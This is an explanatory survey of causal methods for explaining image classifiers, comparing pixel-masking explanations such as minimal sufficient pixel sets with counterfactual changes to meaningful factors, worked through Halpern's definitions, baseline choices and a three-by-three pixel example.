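# Causal tests of image classifiers: changing pixels or changing meaningful factors

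## What it means to test a classifier by changing its input

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse" and "car", or "tumour" and "no tumour". Most are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training on labelled examples, so reading the code doesn't show why a given picture got a given answer. But researchers can change the picture and run the classifier again. Some change pixels. Others change a meaningful property of the scene, such as hair colour or the size of a lesion, and have a second program redraw the picture to match.

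An image classifier takes a grid of numbers as input. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, writes a colour image as a height × width × 3 array, with one number each for red, green and blue at every position. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, therefore has 150,528 numbers. The classifier usually outputs a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A *flip* is a change in that answer.

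Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, point out that a good explanation of a classifier's answer can raise a user's confidence in that answer, and that an explanation that makes no sense may indicate a problem with the system. Even classifiers with excellent test scores can have such problems. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older design built on Fisher vectors. Both were trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both did well on horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small source tag that had gone unnoticed. A *saliency map*, which scores each pixel by its importance to the answer, showed that the important pixels for the Fisher-vector classifier lay on the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, that classifier's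 "horse" answer weakened or disappeared, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call a cue like this a *shortcut*. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists several from medicine, including surgical skin markings, chest drains in X-rays and the make of an MRI scanner.

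### Correlation and intervention

Cutting out the tag was an *intervention*, which means setting part of the input to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and observing the classifier's output. Comparing pictures that happen to have tags with pictures that don't shows only a correlation. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. The barometer reading tracks the pressure in the boiler, so anyone can estimate the pressure from the reading. But breaking the barometer and forcing its reading to zero doesn't change the pressure.

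The same thing can happen inside a program. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) take a function of two binary inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and data in which the two inputs are always equal. In those data x₂ predicts the output perfectly, but setting x₂ by hand doesn't change the output, because the function ignores it. They then compute each input's Shapley value, a popular way of dividing the credit for an output among the inputs. The share given to x₂ is plus or minus a quarter when computed from the correlations in the data, but zero, the correct value, when computed from interventions.

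Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, found the same in a network trained to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones, using artificial images that each contained a single coloured stripe. In the training set, 90% of the horizontal stripes were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Given enough data, the network still learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a stripe did not change the network's answer. TCAV, a method that works from correlations, nevertheless gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

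*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the complaint to most methods that score input features, including all those based on gradients, such as many saliency maps. This is a strict reading, because a gradient does measure how a vanishingly small change in a pixel would affect the output, though not how removing the whole tag would.

Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so drains and collapsed lungs often appear together in hospital data. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. In the researchers' own test of another model, the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. Both tests compare different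 patients, and those with drains may differ in other ways, such as how visible the collapse is. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a model may encode a cue without relying on it. Stronger evidence of reliance comes from changing the cue while leaving the clinical content alone.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, manipulated one cue, the direction from which an X-ray was taken (the view). They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using training data in which the disease was increasingly correlated with the view. Then they had a generative model redraw X-rays as if taken from the other direction. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% for the classifier with unbiased training data to 47% for the one with the most biased. AUROC on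 real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and did not reveal this increase. The redrawing itself may be one reason that 11% of predictions changed even with unbiased training data. In the paper's quality checks, a separate classifier recovered the original fluid status in only about 73% of images after a change of view. Some of that shortfall may be the separate classifier's own error, but some may be real damage to the signs of disease.

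### Pixels and factors

A *pixel intervention* masks or alters chosen pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Testers replace masked pixels with a *baseline value*, which may be black, grey, a blur or a generated filling. To save effort, they often group pixels into *superpixels* and keep or mask each group as a unit. Sometimes the classifier gives the same answer even when every pixel outside a small set is at the baseline value. That set is then a *sufficient pixel set*, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) treats a minimal sufficient set as the explanation of the answer.

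*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) explicitly states the simple causal model behind this, in which pixels are causally independent of one another and jointly cause the classification. "Independent" here means that overwriting one number in the file changes no other number, even though neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. Janzing and colleagues likewise treat an algorithm's inputs as the causes of its output and distinguish them from the features of the real object. A tester who takes this approach doesn't need a theory of how lungs or horses work.

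*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) treats hair colour, age and make-up as variables that describe a face but are not part of the classifier's input, so setting one of them requires producing a new image. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) compares breaking a sensor in the camera, which spoils the picture but leaves the object as it was, with swapping the object before taking the picture. That paper is about an image's true label, not a classifier's output, but the comparison is still useful here. Changing pixels resembles breaking the sensor, and changing meaningful factors resembles swapping the object.

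The swap requires a *generative model*, a model trained to produce images like those in a dataset. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the three kinds that matter most here:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. Training rewards faithful rebuilding and also keeps the numbers close to a simple random distribution, so that fresh random numbers decode into new images. The images tend to lack sharpness.
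- A generative adversarial network (GAN) pits two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The results can be very good, but training is unstable.
- A diffusion model starts from a fixed procedure that adds noise to an image, step by step, until only noise is left. A network learns to reverse the steps, and can then turn pure noise into a new image.

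A *latent factor* is one coordinate or direction in a generative model's internal description of an image. It may correspond to shape, colour or style, or to something no one has a word for. A *named concept* is a property that people have a word for, such as "smiling" or "grass", whether or not a latent factor matches it. If each latent factor controls only one aspect of the image, the description is a *disentangled representation*. Kaddour and colleagues describe an ideal case in which a classifier sorts objects by colour and a generative model has one factor for colour and one for shape. The classifier's answers change when the colour factor is changed, but not when the shape factor is. Models may not be able to learn such cleanly separated factors from images alone.

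Factors, unlike pixel values, can also influence one another. Ageing turns hair grey, but dyeing hair grey doesn't make a person older. A *structural causal model* represents these influences as a set of variables with equations stating how each is determined by others. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant. The tester can then work out what else should change and generate a *counterfactual image*, a version of the same picture with those changes made. Running the classifier on this image shows what it would have output if the factor had been different.

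Goyal and colleagues observe that changing pixels is trivial, but the number of possible changes is enormous. They note that there are far fewer options when changing concepts, but each one requires a process that can generate images.

### One image or the whole classifier

The Ferrari test used a single picture, so its result is a *local* explanation, which covers the classifier's answer to one image. A *global* explanation covers the classifier's behaviour over a whole class or dataset, and the two can differ. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the saliency maps of all the horse pictures, they found that the Fisher-vector classifier based its answers on four different things: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other surroundings of riding. An explanation of any one photograph might have revealed only one of these.

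Masking tests usually give local explanations. Factor tests are better suited to global ones because the same factor exists for every image. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) varies a learned factor across its range and presents the resulting series of images as a global explanation, while Goyal and colleagues average the effect of a concept over many images. An average near zero can mean that the concept has no effect or that its effects on different images cancel out.

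### A three-by-three example

There are 2⁹ = 512 possible images of three by three pixels in which each pixel is black or white. A classifier labels an image "bar" if at least one full row is black, and "no bar" otherwise. The image to explain has black top and bottom rows.

```
original        two pixels changed      black rows set to 0

■ ■ ■           □ ■ ■                   □ □ □
□ □ □           □ □ □                   □ □ □
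■ ■ ■           ■ ■ □                   □ □ □

"bar"           "no bar"                "no bar"
```

No single pixel change flips the answer. Whitening a pixel in the top or bottom row leaves the other row whole, and blackening a pixel in the middle row leaves both whole. A saliency map that scored each pixel by changing it alone would be blank. Nine of the 36 possible pairs of changes flip the answer, each by whitening one pixel in the top row and one in the bottom row. Chockler and Halpern give a parallel case in which two arsonists each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match is enough. Only taking away both matches would have saved the forest.

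If masking uses white as the baseline value, the top row alone is a minimal sufficient pixel set, and so is the bottom row. If it uses black, the classifier still outputs "bar" when the entire image is masked, so the empty set counts as sufficient and the explanation is worthless. The result also depends on how pixels are grouped into superpixels. If the superpixels are rows, the tester has to whiten two of them to flip the output. If they are columns, whitening any one is enough because it breaks both black rows.

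The factor "number of black rows" has the value two here. Setting it to zero flips the answer in one step, but setting it to one does not. Of the 512 images, 343 have zero black rows, and in a real test the generative model determines which of them is used. In the drawing above, every pixel in a row that stops being black turns white, so setting the factor to zero changes six pixels when changing two would have been enough.

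The list of nine pairs is exact, and finding it required only the classifier. It shows how small a change is enough and where to make it, but it doesn't include the idea of a row. A reader has to notice the rows, which is easy with nine pixels but impractical in an image 224 pixels on a side, where there are about 1.26 billion pairs. The factor describes the row directly, but it doesn't show the size or location of the smallest change, and someone who already knew the rule had to choose it. "Number of black pixels" would have been a much worse factor, because of the 84 images with six black pixels, 57 contain a full black row and 27 do not.

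A factor test can also fail to tell two classifiers apart. Suppose a rival classifier answers "bar" whenever at least five pixels are black. Like the original classifier, it answers "bar" for the original image, keeps that answer when any single pixel is changed, and changes it when the number of black rows is set to zero. Changing pixels in pairs reveals the difference, because fifteen of the pairs flip the rival's answer. Setting the number of black rows to one also flips only the rival's answer, but a tester who tried only zero would have missed this.

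Pixel maps can also miss differences between classifiers. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) applied three saliency methods to a classifier for "big nose" and another for "pointy nose". The maps highlighted the nose for both, even though the two classifiers' outputs are inversely related.

For real classifiers, we need to know whether changing pixels or changing meaningful factors gives better evidence of what the classifier's answer depends on, and what drawbacks each method has. Much of this depends on whether the factors a generative model learns are sound enough to support a causal explanation. A person supplied the right factor in the three-by-three world, but on a chest X-ray a person or a model has to find it.

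## Theory: pixels as the causes

Researchers who treat pixels as causes use a causal model whose variables are the pixels and the classifier's output. The only arrows run from each pixel to the output. The scene, the lighting, the camera and anything else that produced the image stay outside the model and only supply the pixel values. Chockler and Halpern call a full assignment of pixel values a context, so each context corresponds to one possible image. The only equation that matters is the classifier itself, which anyone who can run the program can evaluate.

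### Halpern's definitions

The definitions people apply to this model come from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who developed them partly with Judea Pearl. They define actual causation, which is what it takes for one particular event to have caused another.

Write M for the causal model, u for the context and φ for the outcome, which here is the classifier's answer. "(M, u) ⊨ φ" means that φ is true in that model and context, and "[X ← x]φ" means that φ would be true if someone set the variables X to the values x. The event X = x is an *actual cause* of φ under three conditions:

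- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The cause and the outcome both really occur.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set of variables W with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. Changing X while holding W at its actual values removes the outcome.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

A well-known example from the philosopher Ned Hall shows what W is for. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, so removing her throw alone doesn't reveal it as a cause. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is an actual cause.

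If changing one pixel never changes another, W can stay empty, and AC2 only requires that changing some pixels flips the answer. In the three-by-three image, changing one pixel from each black row flips the answer, so the nine such pairs are the actual causes of "bar". Neither row is an actual cause by itself.

Most people would rather point to a complete row. Halpern's *sufficient cause* fits that intuition better. It has four conditions:

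- SC1: The same as AC1.
- SC2: At least one variable in X is part of an actual cause of φ, possibly together with variables outside X.
- SC3: (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′. Setting X to x guarantees the outcome whatever else is in the image.
- SC4: X is minimal. No smaller part of it satisfies SC1 to SC3.

The top row qualifies because blackening it produces "bar" in all 512 images, each of its pixels belongs to three of the nine pairs, and blackening only two of its pixels wouldn't be enough. The bottom row qualifies for the same reasons.

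An *explanation* is then defined relative to a set K of contexts, so the person asking can leave out possibilities that don't matter to them. X = x explains φ relative to K if SC3 holds throughout K, SC2 holds in every context in K where X = x and φ are both true, K contains at least one such context, and X is minimal.

Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues applied a simplified version of Halpern's definition of explanation to classifiers in 2021. It requires some part of the explanation to be an actual cause without being combined with other variables. Chockler and Halpern object with the example of an election in which three people may vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to win. "A voted for the candidate" is an explanation by Halpern's definition. By the simplified version, only the conjunction of all three votes is an explanation, because when all three voted for the candidate, all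 three votes would have to change to alter the result. Similarly, the ears and nose in a photograph of a cat might be enough for the answer "cat", and so might the tail and hind paws, but the simplified version would accept only the combination.

### Explanations that hold most of the time

Few sets of pixels guarantee an answer in every context. Chockler and Halpern therefore also use *partial explanations*, which have a goodness (α, β):

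- α is a lower bound on the probability that SC2 holds, among the contexts in K where X = x and φ are both true.
- β is a lower bound on the probability, over all of K, that setting X to x produces φ.

Suppose all 512 three-by-three images are equally likely and the candidate explanation is "the two leftmost pixels of the top row are black". Of the 128 ways to fill in the other seven pixels, 79 give "bar", so β is 79/128, or about 0.62. The top row is complete in 64 of those 79 images, and either pixel belongs to an actual cause only in those 64, so α is 64/79, or about 0.81. The explanation "the whole top row is black" has goodness (1, 1).

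These numbers depend on how likely each image is, which nobody really knows for photographs. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) avoid this problem in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* by taking K to be all partial coverings of the one image under study and assuming that each covering is equally likely.

### The definitions that tools use

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* simplifies the model further. A pixel variable no longer holds a colour. It is 1 if the pixel shows its original value and 0 if it shows the baseline value, and the output O is 1 if the class is the same as for the original image. Write u₀ for the context in which every pixel is at the baseline value and u₁ for the untouched image. A set of pixels V is a minimal sufficient pixel set if

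- (M, u₀) ⊨ [V ← 1](O = 1), meaning that revealing V on an otherwise blank image restores the original class, and
- no smaller part of V does the same.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adds a condition for necessity, that masking V in the original image changes the class, written (M, u₁) ⊨ [V ← 0](O = 0). A set is a *complete explanation* if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller part of it is both.

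With a white baseline, neither of the three-by-three image's minimal sufficient sets (the top row and the bottom row) is complete, because masking one row leaves the other in place. A complete explanation must contain one whole black row and one pixel of the other, four pixels in all, and there are six such sets.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* includes a proof that a minimal sufficient pixel set is an actual cause in Halpern's sense, provided that the blank image has a different class from the original. The effect in this case is the blank image's failure to get the original class. The top row qualifies as a cause because the blank image would be classified as "bar" if that row were showing. The actual causes of the original image's "bar" classification are still the nine pairs. So "these pixels caused the answer" can mean two things, and in this example no set of pixels fits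 both.

Finding exact minimal sets is intractable for normal-sized images, so tools approximate them. The best known of these tools is ReX, from the same group of researchers, which masks smaller and smaller superpixels.

Kelly and Chockler call a classifier monotonic if revealing more of the original image never changes the answer once a sufficient set is visible. They prove that for such a classifier every minimal sufficient set shares a pixel with every set whose masking flips the answer. The row classifier is monotonic if the baseline is white, but real networks are not. In one photograph of a ladybug, a small set of pixels was sufficient for "ladybug", but revealing a few more (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the answer to a young newt, although the complete photograph was again a "ladybug". Chockler, Kelly and Kroening had treated sufficiency on a blank background as equivalent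 to Halpern's explanation over all partial coverings of the image, but the ladybug set passes the blank-background test and fails in the covering that shows the extra pixels.

The basic definition also leaves out the classifier's confidence. A ResNet50 network classified one photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. It gave the minimal sufficient set the same class, but with a confidence of only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler introduce a threshold δ and count a set only if its confidence is at least δ times the original. With this requirement, the complete explanation of the washbasin had a confidence of 0.757, higher than that of the whole photograph, and the network classified the image as a toilet seat when the explanation was masked. Matching the original confidence of 0.6 exactly required 82% of the photograph.

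### Several explanations of one image

An image can have many minimal sufficient sets. None can contain another, so Chockler, Kelly and Kroening use Sperner's theorem to show that an image with n pixels has at most "n choose ⌊n/2⌋" such sets, or 126 for nine pixels. The rival classifier that answers "bar" whenever at least five pixels are black reaches this limit on an all-black image, because any five pixels are sufficient. On the original image it has six minimal sufficient sets of five pixels each, whereas the row classifier has two sets of three. A full list of the sets would therefore distinguish the two classifiers, but a single set might not be enough to show that the rival only counts black pixels.

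Real photographs have far fewer non-overlapping sets, but usually more than one. Chockler and colleagues searched for up to ten such sets in each of 3,923 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with a ResNet50 as the classifier. About 92% of the photographs had more than one set, and the most common number was three. The share fell to 48% when each set also had to reach 90% of the original confidence.

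Stopping at the first sufficient set is risky, as one of the paper's examples shows. The network classified a photograph of a tennis player as "racket". Two of the sufficient sets included parts of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. A third was a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25.

### How much depends on the baseline value

The table applies the definitions to two of the three-by-three images, the original and the version with two pixels changed. In the changed version, the top-left and bottom-right corners are white and the classifier outputs "no bar".

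| Image and answer | Baseline | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal sets whose masking flips the answer | Complete explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "bar" | White | 2 (top row, bottom row) | 9 pairs | 6, of four pixels each |
| Original, "bar" | Black | 1 (the empty set) | None | None |
| Two pixels changed, "no bar" | White | 1 (the empty set) | None | None |
| Two pixels changed, "no bar" | Black | 3, of three pixels each | 3 (top-left pixel, bottom-right pixel, middle row) | 3, of three pixels each |

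The first two rows of the table use the same classifier and image and differ only in the filling. With black filling, the classifier already labels the blank image a "bar", so no amount of masking can remove that label. Kelly and Chockler state that a complete explanation always exists, because the whole image is one if nothing smaller is. The result with black filling shows that this is true only if the classifier gives the blank image a different label from the original.

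Real networks don't have such an obvious good choice of baseline. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX, notes that the tool guarantees sufficiency only against the baseline it is given. The default is zero, but ReX inserts this value after the image is preprocessed. Preprocessing often subtracts an average colour, and zero then stands for that average rather than black.

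*Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) tests how the choice of filling affects results for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet. It computes sufficient regions with white, black, random and average-coloured fillings, then groups the images by how many regions they have. Images with only one or two regions had relatively low accuracy whichever filling was used. But accuracy rose consistently with the number of regions only for the average colour, and the difference between fillings was clearest for images with many regions. So these counts depend at least partly on the filling.

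*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that a black or grey patch looks empty to a person but may carry information for a network, because the network has learned from particular images. The paper suggests choosing the baseline separately for each network, by constructing an image that produces no activation at its output. Realistic filling has a different problem, which is that it can restore the cue the tester meant to remove. In the paper's example, a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. The snow is masked first, and the filling program replaces it with reconstructed snow.

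One remedy, which Kelly and Chockler allow, is to require sufficiency against several fillings at once. A filling can even be another photograph. In the three-by-three image, the two rows are the minimal sets that work against both white and black. A set that works against several fillings contains a minimal set for each one separately. Kelly and Chockler's lemma states the opposite inclusion, but here the row contains the empty set. In the extreme case of all possible fillings, K contains every image and no baseline is needed. Kelly and Chockler prove that the result is then the same as an "abductive explanation" from logic-based research. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* argues against going that far because the results are much less intuitive for images. That seems plausible, since tiny adversarial changes can fool many networks, so a set that withstands every possible change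 elsewhere may have to include most of the picture.

Janzing and colleagues take an intermediate position. They hold the chosen inputs fixed and average the output over the natural joint distribution of the other inputs, without adjusting that distribution to fit the fixed ones. For images, this would mean pasting the chosen pixels onto many real pictures. The backgrounds would be realistic, unlike a single arbitrary colour, but the seams would be unnatural.

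### Explaining "no tumour"

Chockler and Halpern argue that the same definitions cover explanations of absence. A set of pixels explains the answer "no tumour" if their values make that answer very likely and at least one of them belongs to a set of pixels that, if changed, would produce the answer "tumour".

Rare findings complicate this. If nearly all scans get the answer "no tumour", one arbitrary pixel can have high α and β. Most images with that pixel value are tumour-free anyway, and in some other image the same pixel may be part of a tumour. Chockler and Halpern suggest taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely sites. They compare this to a radiologist pointing to the most suspicious regions and saying why each is harmless. If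 doctors know the minimum size of a tumour, a simpler explanation is a "net" of healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them.

The three-by-three classifier has a net too, made of one white pixel in each row, which rules out every possible bar. The image with two changed pixels has three such nets, which are the three sets in the last row of the table. Masking finds them only with a black baseline, because black creates a bar wherever the kept pixels allow one. With a white baseline, the empty set is sufficient because an all-white image has no bar. Brain scans pose the same difficulty if the classifier answers "no tumour" for a blank scan, and it is hard to think of a single pixel value that would create tumours as black creates bars. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* therefore calls masking explanations less insightful for negative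 answers and constructs counterfactual images instead.

*Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) had already proposed explaining an answer partly by "pertinent negatives", things that must be absent for that answer. For example, cough, cold and fever are consistent with both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The paper applies the idea to handwritten digits on a black background, where a pixel value of zero means no ink. Photographs and scans generally have no pixel value that so clearly means something is absent.

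When Chockler and Halpern wrote, no tool could explain why a classifier found something absent, such as a tumour in a brain scan. Existing tools rank pixels by importance, but the pixels of a tumour-free scan have no obvious ranking because a tumour can appear anywhere in the brain. *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) has since introduced a tool for this, called nito. It computes a template in advance from the classifier and the dataset, then projects it onto each new scan, so its output is arguably closer to a global explanation than to an account of one patient's scan.

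### Are pixels causally independent?

Pixels are causally independent if setting some of them leaves the rest unchanged. Chockler and Halpern prove that when this holds, SC2 follows from the other three conditions for a sufficient cause, under some mild assumptions, such as that at least one change to the pixels would alter the classifier's answer. A tester then only has to check sufficiency and minimality, so independence is a large part of the justification for masking tools.

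One of their abstract examples, restated for pixels, shows what can go wrong without it. Pixel A copies pixel B, both are on, and the classifier outputs "active" if at least one is on. Turning B off also turns A off and changes the output, so B is an actual cause. Turning A off leaves B on and the output unchanged, so A is not part of any actual cause, even though A being on guarantees the output "active". A masking tool, which can blank either pixel separately, would list each pixel as a minimal sufficient set.

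Chockler and Halpern also translate the story of Suzy and Billy into two pixels, where switching one on turns the other off. They think that pixels may well have causal connections, that no current method accounts for these connections, and that good explanations will need to.

Chockler has since defended the opposite assumption, that pixels are causally independent, with other co-authors. The June 2026 version of *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* argues that this assumption is accurate for images, not just convenient, because classifiers work on data rather than on what the data represent. On this view, masking some pixels disrupts correlations but does not change the other pixels. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening had earlier given the example of a cat whose ear is hidden behind an object, which leaves the pixels showing its eye unchanged.

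The two positions are partly about different things. In the array that reaches the classifier, the pixel values are independent by construction, even for the copied pixel. The copying happens earlier, in the camera or the file, so a tester who edits the array afterwards can set A without changing B. An engineer needs the model that includes the copying to find out which sensor element to repair, but not to find out which numbers the classifier responds to.

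Few of the causal connections in the scene run from pixel to pixel. The ear and the eye appear together because there is a cat in front of the camera. Removing the cat would change both groups of pixels, and no single mask represents that change unless somebody decides what the camera would have recorded in the cat's place.

Supporters of independence don't always distinguish the array from the world either. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening say that the assumption is false for tables of data, and *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) likewise calls it true for images and a reasonable approximation in other domains. But a program can overwrite one cell of a table as easily as one pixel, so if only the array matters, independence is exact for tables too. If a person's age and income count as dependent because one influences the other in life, the standard is now about the world, and by that standard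 pixels aren't obviously independent.

Janzing and colleagues avoid the problem by separating real features from program inputs, so their calculation doesn't depend on how the real features affect one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) deliberately makes no such separation and builds the real-world causal relationships into the explanation. Both approaches are legitimate, but for different questions. Covering the chest drain on an X-ray can show whether the classifier uses those pixels, but not what it would have predicted if the doctors had never inserted the drain, because the lung might then have looked different as well.

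## Theory: features and latent factors as the causes

Most people who ask why a classifier gave its answer want an explanation in terms of features such as drains, smiles or tumours, not pixel values. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) explain how such features can be causes even though an image consists only of pixels.

### Visual causes

The theory applies to anything that reacts to an image, such as a person, an animal, a neuron or a robot. The image is I, and the reaction T is either 1 or 0. Hidden variables H, which represent the state of the world, determine the image. Some of them may also influence T other than through the image.

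A feature is a function of the pixels, for example "contains a complete black row". Pixels constitute a feature, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing it. One thing can cause another only if somebody could, at least to some extent, change the two independently, and nobody can remove a black row from an image without changing pixels. So pixels and features, which Chalupka and colleagues call micro-variables and macro-variables, describe the same image at two levels and are not competing causes of the classifier's answer.

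A manipulation, written man(I = i), replaces the image with image i and leaves the hidden variables alone. All possible images then fall into groups in two ways:

- In the *observational partition*, images i and j belong together if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j). They predict the reaction equally well when they turn up naturally.
- In the *causal partition*, they belong together if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)). They have the same effect when somebody puts them in place.

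The *visual cause* of T is the variable C whose value identifies the image's causal class.

The paper's running example uses bars, which are complete rows or columns of black pixels. Two hidden random variables, H₁ and H₂, are each either on or off. H₁ adds vertical bars to the image, and H₂ adds horizontal ones. T = 1 is more likely when H₁ is on, and also when the image contains a horizontal bar. Suppose the images are three by three pixels, which gives 512 possible images, and the probability that T = 1 is 0.1 with neither influence, 0.4 with H₁ alone, 0.5 with a horizontal bar alone and 0.8 with both.

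| Bars in the image | Number of images | P(T = 1) when observed | P(T = 1) when put in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 78 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 78 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both | 91 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The last column averages over the two states of H₁, because drawing a vertical bar by hand doesn't change the coin. There are four observational classes but only two causal ones, and the visual cause is the presence of a horizontal bar. Vertical bars are a *spurious correlate*, meaning that they predict T without affecting it.

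In this example the causal partition merges observational classes and never splits one. The paper's main result, the Causal Coarsening Theorem, states that almost all the probability distributions that produce a given observational partition (all but a set of measure zero) also produce a causal partition that is a coarsening of it. If the 0.5 in the table were 0.4, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would predict T equally well but have different effects, so the causal partition would not be a coarsening. The proof shows that such a coincidence requires the probabilities to satisfy a non-trivial polynomial equation, whose solutions have measure zero in the space of possible distributions. An experimenter who knows the observational classes therefore needs to test only one image from each, which here means four experiments instead of 512.

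Chalupka and colleagues also define a *manipulator function*, which finds the smallest change that has a chosen effect. Given an image i, a target class k and a distance d between images, it returns

M(i, k) = the image î with C(î) = k that minimises d(i, î).

Strictly, an intervention on the visual cause should leave the spurious correlate unchanged. The manipulator function doesn't check this, and instead relies on small changes being unlikely to affect much else.

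In a simulation of the two-bar example, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the visual cause and used it to propose edits that should change T. They then looked up the true effect of each edit and added the results to the training data. Almost 40% of the edits failed in the first round, and about 6% after twenty. By then the edits added or removed horizontal bars and left the vertical ones unchanged. The early failures resemble adversarial examples because they changed the network's prediction but not what it was supposed to predict.

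### The visual cause of a classifier's answer

An ordinary image classifier is deterministic and receives nothing but the image. No hidden variable can reach its output by another route, so if f is the classifier,

P(T = 1 | man(I = i)) = P(T = 1 | I = i) = 1 if f(i) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The two partitions are then identical. Each causal class is the set of images that get the same answer, and no spurious correlate is left over. The visual cause of the classifier's answer is therefore the answer itself. For the row classifier, it separates the images with a black row from those without. For a network that detects smiles, it is "whatever this network labels a smile", which is true but doesn't explain the network's answer.

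This doesn't eliminate shortcuts, because whether a cue is a cause or a spurious correlate depends on what T stands for. The source tag on the horse photographs is a spurious correlate if T is the presence of a horse, but a cause if T is the Fisher-vector classifier's answer.

The manipulator function remains informative, but it still explains the answer in terms of pixels. If distance is the number of changed pixels, the "no bar" images nearest to the three-by-three image with two black rows are those produced by the nine pairs of changes that are actual causes in Halpern's sense. With a real network, the nearest image that gets a different answer often differs from the original only by noise that a person can't see.

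The classifier's behaviour also fits several descriptions in terms of features equally well. "At least one row is black", "the fullest row has three black pixels" and "the top, middle or bottom row is complete" are true of exactly the same images among the 512, so no experiment on the classifier could show that one of them is the real reason. Choosing meaningful factors therefore requires something beyond the classifier's behaviour.

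The most direct addition is human labels. People decide that hair colour or grass is a factor, and the tester measures its effect, as in the CaCE method of Goyal and colleagues. A weaker requirement is realism, which allows only images that could plausibly have come from the dataset. This excludes invisible noise but doesn't divide the remaining variation into factors. The third option is to require independent factors, so that each can vary without the others. This has attracted researchers who work with generative models because it seems to need no labels.

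### Ambiguous interventions

Even a feature that everyone understands can be hard to intervene on. Suppose an image is a single row of three black pixels, and a classifier outputs 1 if at least two pixels are black. The feature is "the bar is complete", and the tester wants to know how breaking the bar changes the output. There are seven ways to break it. Clearing one pixel (three ways) leaves the output at 1, while clearing two (three ways) or all three (one way) changes it to 0.

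The bar's measured effect on the classifier's answer depends on how the tester changes the bar. A tester who makes the smallest possible change finds no effect, one who erases the whole bar finds a complete effect, and one who picks among the seven ways at random flips the answer 57% of the time. All three results are correct, because the testers carried out different interventions under the same name.

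Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, analyse this problem with a medical example. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In their invented numbers, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 for someone with high LDL and low HDL and 0.1 for someone with low LDL and high HDL, though both have "medium" total cholesterol. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so bringing everyone to a medium level could make the rate much lower or much higher, depending on the diet or drug.

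Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer what setting total cholesterol to medium would do. An analyst can honestly give the whole range (0.1 or 0.8), average over the possibilities using prior probabilities, or say that the question has no determinate answer. The fourth option, giving one number without a warning, is misleading. They point out that a randomised trial would produce such a number, because its results would not show that the number depended on how the doctors had changed the cholesterol level.

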